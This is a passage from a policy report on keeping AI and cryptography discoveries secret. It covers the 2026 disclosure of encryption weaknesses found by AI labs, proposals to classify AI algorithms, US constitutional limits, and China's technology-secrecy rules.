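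Before making the findings public, Anthropic sent drafts to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 leading cryptographers. It also presented the findings at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reports. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out in that article that nobody can test such an attack by running it, because the quantum computers it needs do not exist. A machine-checked proof partly solves this problem, since anyone can verify the reasoning on an ordinary computer.

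*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the panel found the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Cryptographers who had no part in the work could therefore say within days of publication what it affected and how much it mattered.

For more than a week before November 30, rumors spread that AI companies were hiding a breakthrough that could end internet security. The companies were withholding something other than the lattice results, although the Hindustan Times article on the risk to cryptography traced the rumors to those results and treated Anthropic's announcement as the explanation.

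### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

Most of what is known about the early part of this story comes from newspapers and unnamed sources. VandeHei reported in Axios on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center over the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to this account, the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

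The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times broke the story on December 3, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. The agency made the request some weeks earlier, before the rumors began. It wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, whose report Khaleej Times published as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

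The first official announcement came on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." In a separate notice, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice the same day.

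Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Matishak and Martin (2026) could not tell whether the warning concerned the lattice papers (*Feds*), while Otto (2026) linked the two (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British officials said the warning and the papers were separate, according to IBTimes UK (*Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*). Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that there had been a discovery and that it was new and valid, according to HeadTopics (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*).

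On December 5 the companies confirmed the main facts in a joint statement on the websites of Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them. The government's warning referred to these findings, which were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when." They did not mention a request to pause.

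VandeHei reported the next day that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and build on it, which may explain the request. VandeHei also reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. In their statement, the companies say only that they had stressed the need to move "responsibly and quickly."

### What the public learned

The table combines the statements of the companies and the agencies. It leaves out claims that rest only on newspaper reports.

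| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet, and have always existed | Which encryption systems have them |
| The discovery | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made it separately, in recent months | The methods, the exact dates, and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack would take, and when one might become practical |
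| What is unaffected | NIST's post-quantum standards | Which older systems remain safe, and for how long |
| What to do | Move to the post-quantum standards quickly | How far the new findings should change the order in which organizations replace their systems |

The agencies carefully denied only an "immediate and widespread" threat, which did not rule out one that was immediate but narrow, or widespread but a few years away. The NSA's separate notice was more alarming, and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to Arab News, the British government told the public there was no imminent risk to everyday encryption and that people should simply keep their devices up to date.

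The companies' own plans give a better idea of the urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum encryption, but now intend to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for the most critical systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most valuable systems. The two companies that know most about the weaknesses are therefore trying to finish at least three years before the government has to. They are also hurrying because they are obvious targets for spies, but an outsider could reasonably treat their schedule as a warning.

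Some organizations know more than the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing on something important and could not yet share all the details. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the government plans to give banks, power companies and other critical businesses the information they need to upgrade. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

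Everyone else has to plan without knowing which encryption is weak. Soghoian fears that organizations will panic and replace their encryption too fast, with little testing, which could be expensive and take important systems offline. NIST expressed confidence in the new standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but its statement did little to help these organizations because it named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private discoveries. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

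### What the announcement tells a rival

A foreign laboratory that read only the official statements would learn that established encryption has flaws to find, because two companies separately found some while testing unreleased models. Until December, a laboratory might well have spent months of computing time on such a search and found nothing, since human experts had studied this encryption for decades. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. But a rival in 1945 still needed years to build factories and produce uranium or plutonium, whereas finding a mathematical weakness mainly requires a good enough model, skilled people and computing power.

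The statements also narrow a rival's search for the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics rather than in particular software, and that they did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both facts are useful to defenders too, and the companies could hardly have left out the second, because nobody would move to new encryption that might have the same flaw.

The NSA's guidance may contain further clues about the hidden discovery. The agency tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that it also accepts larger versions of some established algorithms as a temporary measure. Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered the bounty for the origin of the NSA's curve seeds, compared the flagged methods with the accepted ones and inferred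 that the discovery might concern widely used elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier separately reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does.

Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of this. None of the listed methods is approved for the government's most sensitive networks, so the NSA had reason to want them gone anyway, which makes the clue weaker than it looks. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advice. Soghoian's article describes all three men's views. The episode still shows how hard it is to warn people about a secret weakness, because instructions detailed enough to tell defenders what to replace also suggest where the weakness is.

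News of the reported pause spread just as fast. Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB News, relayed it to its own audience within days in *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*. When a request to stop a line of research becomes public, every foreign government can learn from it which research to pursue.

### The legal basis for withholding the findings

The companies and agencies have mentioned no classification decision, secrecy order or export order that covers the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the restrictions as their own. They say they have limited who can access the findings and are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines." Based on public evidence, the coordination appears voluntary, but that evidence is incomplete because a company under a secret order might not be free to say so.

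The ownership limit would have made it hard for the government to classify the findings against the companies' wishes if the researchers used only their employers' money and models. Neither company has said that it asked for classification or gave the government an interest in the work. The government might have had less trouble if the researchers had already seen classified work on the same subject, which is possible at companies with contracts on secret networks.

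Other laws fit only slightly better. A secrecy order would require a patent application, which neither company has an obvious reason to file. The Commerce Department could try an export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. That might keep the findings from foreign employees, but it would raise the constitutional questions about publishing cryptography that the *Bernstein* case left unsettled.

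The NSA can classify its own work on the weaknesses, including its assessment of how serious they are and any record that it already knew about them. Experts who learned the details from a classified government briefing would have a legal duty to stay silent, while those who learned them from a company might have signed only a private agreement. Soghoian does not say which kind of promise the experts made.

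No public procedure clearly governs the decision to withhold such weaknesses. Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies weigh whether to reveal a security flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks this process favors secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Only people with access to classified records know whether the NSA found these weaknesses earlier and kept them to exploit. If it did, the public lost years in which it could have replaced the encryption without rushing.

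The reported request goes further than the NSA's voluntary review of academic papers in the 1980s, because it concerned whether the companies should do the research at all. The companies could refuse, but they depend on the government's goodwill when it reviews their unreleased models. An agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic also doesn't bind anyone else, so an academic or a foreign company that finds the same weakness can publish it without breaking the agreement.

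### Delay and its critics

The case for withholding the methods is strong. Organizations need years to replace encryption in banks, satellites, factories and old equipment that nobody can update, and criminals could use a published attack long before the work was finished. According to the NSA, adversaries are also recording encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. New encryption cannot protect messages already recorded. If their encryption has a hidden weakness, they stay private only until an adversary finds the weakness or steals the method for exploiting it.

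A pause in research is harder to justify, although the risk of theft is a real argument for one. A thief can't steal an attack that nobody has developed, and a small, closely supervised team has fewer people to bribe or deceive.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts delays in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems. But she argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research in which people tried to break each other's systems. She also doubts that a few laboratories or a single country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop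 adversaries from making the same one. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited her argument in their joint statement, have an interest in continuing their research.

Goldwasser's argument depends on how close the rivals are. If a foreign laboratory could find the weaknesses within months, a pause would use up the defenders' lead and gain little. If it could get them only by theft, a pause would help, at least until the companies improved their security. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic support her argument, because a result that two companies reach at about the same time is probably within reach of a third. The discoveries are weaker evidence about foreign laboratories, which may have less computing power and less advanced models.

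The companies seem to have sided with her. AFP took their statement as a sign that they are still testing their models on encryption. Both are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the safeguards can distinguish honest researchers from attackers, academics will have to test the same encryption without the best models, while the companies' own teams continue testing in private.

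## Proposals to make AI algorithms secret

The encryption weaknesses of 2026 could do harm once published. A new architecture or training method is rarely dangerous in that way, but it can make every later model cheaper or more capable. Some researchers have therefore looked at laws that would restrict such methods even when a private company or a university invents them. The United States has no such law. A proposed US statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act and an article in a draft treaty describe how one might work. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, helped write about both, so the two proposals are not independent support for the idea.

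### What better algorithms are worth

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation language models needed for a given level of ability about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computation needed falls to roughly a third in a year, so one chip can do the work that three did a year earlier.

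Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. As a rough check, the researchers looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. This method, which they called quite unreliable, gave results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

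The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. It looks at models that reached a given level with less computation than any before them. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few models drive the result, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The estimate may therefore reflect how fast latecomers catch up more than how fast the best methods improve. The speed of catching up is still useful to a government that wants to know how long a lead will last.

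These estimates imply very different timelines. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The requirement for an equally capable model would fall to 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years with a threefold gain each year, about two and a half years with a sixfold gain, and less than 14 months with a sixtyfold gain.

Algorithmic gains also multiply the gains from hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips and larger budgets increase the computation in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. With better algorithms, it puts the total at about tenfold, which it describes as conservative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine a threefold gain from algorithms with a fivefold increase in computation. On their figures, a country that kept buying chips but got no new algorithms would advance fivefold a year instead of fifteenfold.

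But according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may come from growing computation rather than a steady supply of new ideas, because some methods help more at larger scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, which was a huge improvement on the earlier LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model. If this explanation is right, part of the yearly gain comes from using published methods on more chips, and a secrecy law can't make those methods secret again. The average new secret would then be worth less than the yearly figures suggest, although a rare one as important as the transformer would still be worth a lot.

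### Why the best ideas are hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as architectures and ways of cleaning data, concern the main training run. Others improve a model after that run, or help a finished model work faster or give better answers. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge already public.

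The study lists six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how well an organization can keep it secret, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. The table applies them to the transformer, as if Google had tried to keep it secret in 2017 instead of publishing it.

| Property | Question | The transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would someone have to copy or remember? | One central idea and a few pages of detail |
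| Access | How many employees need it for their work? | Most of those who build the models |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | In code, documents, model files and people's memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from the product? | Perhaps partly, from the model's speed and answers |
| Transferability | Does it help with other models and tasks? | Yes, with text, images, sound and much else |
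| Shelf life | How long until someone replaces or rediscovers it? | Nobody had replaced it nine years later, but a rival might have rediscovered it much sooner |

Language models before the transformer mostly processed words in order. The transformer's central idea is to process all the words in a passage at once, using information from whichever other words are relevant to each one. Nobody could build a transformer from that description alone, but in 2017 a skilled engineer could have learned from it what to try.

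Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A security team could not detect this kind of leak as it could a transfer of weights. The researchers therefore doubt that an organization can rely on protecting a few "crown jewels".

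An organization may also fail to recognize its most important algorithms in time to keep them secret. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, and an official applying a classification guide in 2017 would have had little reason to connect it with national security.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rival that had obtained this technique before it was published could have made each new generation of its language models more useful.

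### Five levels of protection

The RAND researchers based their advice on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, a search of published work and follow-up interviews. Ten experts attended the workshop in person and another ten contributed separately. Most of the 20 were security specialists, while only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore more informative about how to prevent spying than about how much secrecy would harm research.

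The study describes five levels of protection for insights, which build on RAND's earlier levels for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Small; teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Noticeable; formal compartments, monitoring of staff and no personal devices for research |
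| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Severe; restrictions on travel, publishing and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Extreme; all work takes place at approved secure sites |

At level four, a researcher would leave her phone outside and work in a soundproof room without wireless internet. She would need a second person present to open the most sensitive material, and could use an AI coding assistant only if it ran on the laboratory's own systems. The laboratory would review her publications, restrict her foreign travel and require her to report certain relationships. It would also require her to take vacations, partly so that a colleague could notice anything odd while she was away.

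At level five, a researcher could not work on the protected insights from home. She would need a government security clearance or something equivalent, and might have to live on site. She could belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious problem in AI research because people often combine ideas from several areas. Szilard blamed a similar practice for delaying the atomic bomb. Managers could not relax these rules even during an emergency, such as the failure of an important system.

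Intelligence experts mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against foreign states, while some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Supporters and critics of the strictest rules largely agreed that the rules would be disruptive and that strong security might require them, but disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified the disruption.

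Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should be secret and leave that decision to each organization. Under a classification law, the government would decide.

### Two motives for secrecy

A government might restrict algorithms to keep dangerous abilities from spreading or to keep its own companies ahead, and Mark and Scher mention both reasons. These goals can conflict because whoever holds a secret method can still use it. A law that kept a powerful training method inside a few American laboratories could preserve the country's lead while those laboratories developed the systems that worry safety advocates.

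Companies already keep many methods secret, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* attributes to their commercial interests. In November 2026, Anthropic also gave a safety reason. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason contributed.

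### A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act

In the scheme Mark and Scher analyze, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify AI research, including research the government neither funded nor owned. Scientists could release classified findings only after the government declassified them. Anyone who published without permission would face consequences like those for disclosing other classified information.

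Proposals to make AI algorithms secret are modeled on Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret as soon as it is created. Mark and Scher say that only Congress could extend this approach to AI, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance.

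Congress would first have to define what is secret. A hypothetical definition, "all data concerning methods that reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose AI model", would cover a leading laboratory's private training recipe, but also a student's thesis on optimization and a chip company's faster software for multiplying tables of numbers. A narrower definition would exclude the thesis and the software but might miss the next important architecture, which may not resemble anything officials know.

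The definition would also need frequent updating. Under ordinary procedures, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public may get 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. By the threefold estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process. That would speed up updates but give researchers less chance to point out mistakes before a rule took effect.

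Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI algorithms than for nuclear weapons, because someone who learns a training method may be able to test it on rented chips. Mark and Scher recognize this difference, and also cite Jack Teixeira, who leaked Top Secret documents in online chat rooms in 2023, as evidence that the internet has made secrets harder to contain.

### A treaty that restricts research

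*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until people know how to do so safely. The paper acknowledges that neither government is ready to sign such an agreement.

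The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run would produce results that had previously required nine times as much computation. The draft would restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computation.

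They are concerned about sudden jumps as well as average progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could undermine the treaty with little warning.

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four areas:

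- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation they need
- methods of spreading training across many places to avoid monitoring
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

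The treaty goes further than classification because prohibited research would have to stop, rather than continue in secret as it does at a classified nuclear laboratory. Secrecy would still be necessary when someone made a forbidden discovery by accident. Article IX would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. It would also require a national agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields and impose penalties for violations.

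The coalition could check other countries' compliance by interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The proposal estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, counts relevant researchers more broadly and puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that check a company's code for forbidden methods, and review of papers before publication. Some of these measures do not work well enough yet, and he considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

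### The constitutional argument

In the United States, a law against publishing private AI research would face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms as speech. Engineers write training algorithms in programming languages that other engineers can read, and they discuss and improve the algorithms together. Universities teach similar techniques. In the *Bernstein* litigation, courts treated encryption source code as speech for much the same reason, although the appeals court withdrew its ruling.

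They think it probably does not protect weights. A large model can have trillions of them, and people don't explain ideas to each other by reading out those numbers. Like a program's object code, weights instruct a machine rather than a person.

The distinction between weights and algorithms is not firm. A company might publish weights to share knowledge with researchers, and an algorithm has a practical function as well as a meaning. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software, including restrictions on files for making untraceable guns, because the rules targeted what the software did. A commercial laboratory's algorithms may also receive less protection than an academic's.

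Marking a paper secret doesn't by itself stop anyone from printing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified in 1971, but the government still had to ask the courts to stop newspapers from publishing them. Mark and Scher conclude that if algorithms are speech, using court orders like these to enforce an AI classification law would be a classic prior restraint.

Licensing is a different kind of restraint, and courts accept it more readily if the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can challenge decisions in court, and the government must justify refusals. Mark and Scher think a system for approving model releases could meet these conditions. Courts would apply a tougher test to a ban on publishing research.

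Under the test in Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. One other justice joined that opinion. In its short opinion, the Court said only that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it, so a future court could word the test differently, but the government would still start at a disadvantage.

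The transformer shows how hard the test would be to meet. Publishing it was irreversible, since nobody could have recalled the paper. But any damage would have been indirect and taken years, because other people first had to develop the idea, buy chips and train models. In 2017 the government could not have proved that a method for translating sentences would surely harm the country. The law would be weakest against general ideas, which are often the most valuable, and stronger against a specific result such as a working attack on widely used encryption.

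In the *Progressive* case, a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb, but nobody doubted the bomb's destructive power. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even one as serious as human extinction. In 2025, they saw no demonstration of AI causing destruction on a comparable scale, and they advised lawmakers to provide hard evidence for any law imposing such a restraint.

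The government might cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) in support. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend controls on releasing dangerous models. The case would give less support to a ban on publishing research papers, because it concerned help for particular groups rather than general publication.

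Punishing people after they publish would avoid a prior restraint, but the method would already be public, and a trial might force the government to reveal more of the secret as evidence. A treaty would not solve the problem either, since the First Amendment limits how the United States can enforce one at home.

A company can still keep its own methods secret, and the government can still require secrecy in its contracts. The constitutional barrier mainly protects people who want to publish, such as academics and developers of open models. The leading laboratories, whose methods a rival would most like to have, might not challenge a restriction in court.

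### Rediscovery

Secrecy loses its value once a rival finds the same method independently. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Most people don't own that many chips, but Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group that small.

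He replies that a small experiment is often not enough, because many ideas that work well on a small model fail on a large one. Researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using, and larger experiments are easier to detect. He also expects that under a worldwide ban, most people would obey the law and investors would leave the field. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

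That reply works only for the treaty. An American classification law would not stop laboratories in other countries, and the loss of published American research might encourage them to do more of their own. At best, such a law could delay them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a secret that halves the computation needed equals between seven and eight months of average progress. If they improve sixfold, it equals less than five. Even the transformer's estimated gain would equal only about 13 months of progress at the sixfold rate.

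AI may shorten these periods further. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If rivals' models can also search for better methods, a secret that would have lasted years might last only months. Scher notes that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

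### Lost safety research

Safety researchers need to know how models work, and the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful. Learning from human feedback, for example, made language models more helpful and helped developers train them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If the government had classified it as a capability improvement, fewer people could have used it for safety or studied its faults.

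The treaty proposal argues that halting advances in AI abilities while safety research continues would give that research more time. This argument has merit if officials can separate safety research from research that advances those abilities. Under a national secrecy law, by contrast, models inside classified laboratories would keep improving while safety researchers outside would know less.

The government could give clearances to trusted outsiders, as Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data. This solution has limits, since Anthropic's redactions kept the public from fully examining the evidence for METR's conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, and Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts included an analysis of what might slow further progress.

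### Foreign researchers

US security clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, so a classification law could bar foreign researchers from work they helped create. Export controls could have a similar effect without classification, and the draft treaty lists them as one way the United States could carry out its restrictions.

Supporters could propose special clearances for foreign staff already working on a project. That would limit the immediate disruption but do little for new students and recruits. A researcher who lost access could also take a job abroad and use any methods they remembered there. According to the treaty proposal, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War. A similar program might keep some AI researchers from joining a secret project, though they would have many more legitimate employers to choose from than the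 Soviet scientists had.

### Concentration of power

If only a few laboratories and agencies are allowed to know the best methods, they gain power over everyone else. New companies cannot compete on equal terms, and the public cannot easily judge how the government uses the technology.

The treaty proposal acknowledges that its plan, which includes tracking researchers and monitoring chips, could help an authoritarian government. It argues that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. It suggests narrow powers, oversight by several countries and as much openness as possible.

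This reply holds only if secrecy would stop the race. A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would let approved laboratories continue while keeping their methods from everyone else, so it could concentrate power without preventing superintelligence. Congress could reduce the risk of concentrated power by requiring independent review and an early end date for each secret. The 1954 Act directs officials to encourage the spread of scientific information when this poses no undue risk, but leaves them to decide which risks are undue.

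## China's rules for technology secrets and AI

The US government cannot easily classify an architecture that a private laboratory invents with its own money. Chinese secrecy law has no comparable limit based on ownership, and it treats harm to the country's technological competitiveness as a reason for secrecy. Even so, leading Chinese AI companies publish more of their technology than their American rivals do. The Chinese government has mostly used export rules to control AI, and in October 2026 it proposed stricter ones.

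### Secrecy points

The main statute is the Law on Guarding State Secrets (2024), whose latest revision took effect on May 1, 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that an authority has designated through a legal procedure, and that is restricted to certain people for a limited time. Science and technology is one of the law's seven categories of state secrets. Its three levels of secrecy correspond roughly to the American Top Secret, Secret and Confidential.

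The science ministry and the state secrecy bureau issued more detailed rules for technology, the *Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy* (2015). Under Article 18, whoever designates a technical secret must at the same time decide its name, its level, how long it will last, who may know it, and its "secrecy points" (保密要点). Naming the secret part of a project is therefore compulsory. Article 19 defines secrecy points as the core matters or information that people must keep safe, and lists six kinds:

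- science and technology strategies, policies and special programs that are unsuitable for publication
- the goals, technical route and development process of a secret project
- resources, species, objects, data and information in sensitive fields
- key know-how, parameters and processes
- the secret uses of a scientific result
- other core information whose disclosure would harm national security and interests

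A new architecture or training method would most naturally count as know-how, and a private collection of training data could count as data in a sensitive field. The last item is so broad that the list excludes very little.

Article 11 sets firmer limits. Officials may not make a technical matter secret if any of the following is true:

- It is already public, in China or abroad.
- It would be hard to control who knows it.
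- It has no international competitiveness and no connection with defense or public security.
- It is a traditional craft that has already spread or that depends on natural conditions.

An official therefore cannot classify a model's weights after the developer has posted them online. The rule about control could also exclude a simple training idea that hundreds of engineers already know. The Pentagon's guidance had a similar rule until 2025.

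The 2024 law is weaker than the 2015 provisions on marking secret points (密点). For state secrets in general, it only permits agencies to mark these points where conditions allow. A Chinese government website's summary of the revision, *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), presents this as a step toward more precise classification. The State Council (2024), China's cabinet, also forbids agencies to classify anything they are legally required to publish.

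### Comparison with an American classification guide

Suppose a state institute trains an AI model to run a rare-earth refinery with less waste. Its officials might name three secrecy points: the rewards used in training, the refinery's sensor records, and a plan to use the model at a particular mine. They could not include the published architecture the model is based on. If they chose the middle secrecy level and did not designate the points as separate secrets, all three would have that level and would ordinarily stay secret for no more than 20 years.

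An American guide would divide the same project more finely.

| | Chinese decision on a technical secret | US classification guide |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The secrecy points of each secret | Individual elements, including unclassified ones |
| Level | One for the secret as a whole | One for each element |
| Written reason | Not among the five required items | A legal category, plus statements of value and damage |
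| Usual maximum duration | 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level | 25 years, whatever the level |
| Review | Every year | At least every five years |
| Private work | Eligible, whoever owns it | Eligible only if the government owns or controls it, or had someone produce it |
| Harm to competitiveness | A reason for secrecy if national security and interests are involved | Not enough without damage to national security |

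Chinese officials don't have to give a reason for classifying something, which makes their decisions harder to question later. A reviewer can see what the officials wanted to protect, but not necessarily what damage they expected. The 2015 provisions also don't require officials to list what people may discuss openly.

Under Article 15, any organization or person whose work needs to become a technical secret must first protect it and then apply to an authority that can classify it. Before applying, an individual must have the invention evaluated and shown to be mature and reliable. American researchers, by contrast, can usually keep independent work unclassified.

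If the consequences are serious, the law punishes officials for failing to classify what they should and for classifying what they shouldn't. Failing to classify is probably easier to notice, because it is more obvious who is harmed by a leak than by lost research.

Secrecy also affects how scientists work. Those on a secret project need a security review before they publish a paper or apply for a patent on it, and the project ordinarily cannot employ foreigners. Employers are not allowed to hold a lack of publications against these scientists when awarding prizes or professional titles. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences tells supervisors to break up secret projects before students join, so that each student sees as little of the secret part as possible. It expects most theses to remain public.

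The 2015 provisions don't cover defense technology, which has separate rules. A Chinese version of Lantern, the imaginary Navy project for detecting submarines, would probably fall under those separate rules.

### The export catalogue and TikTok

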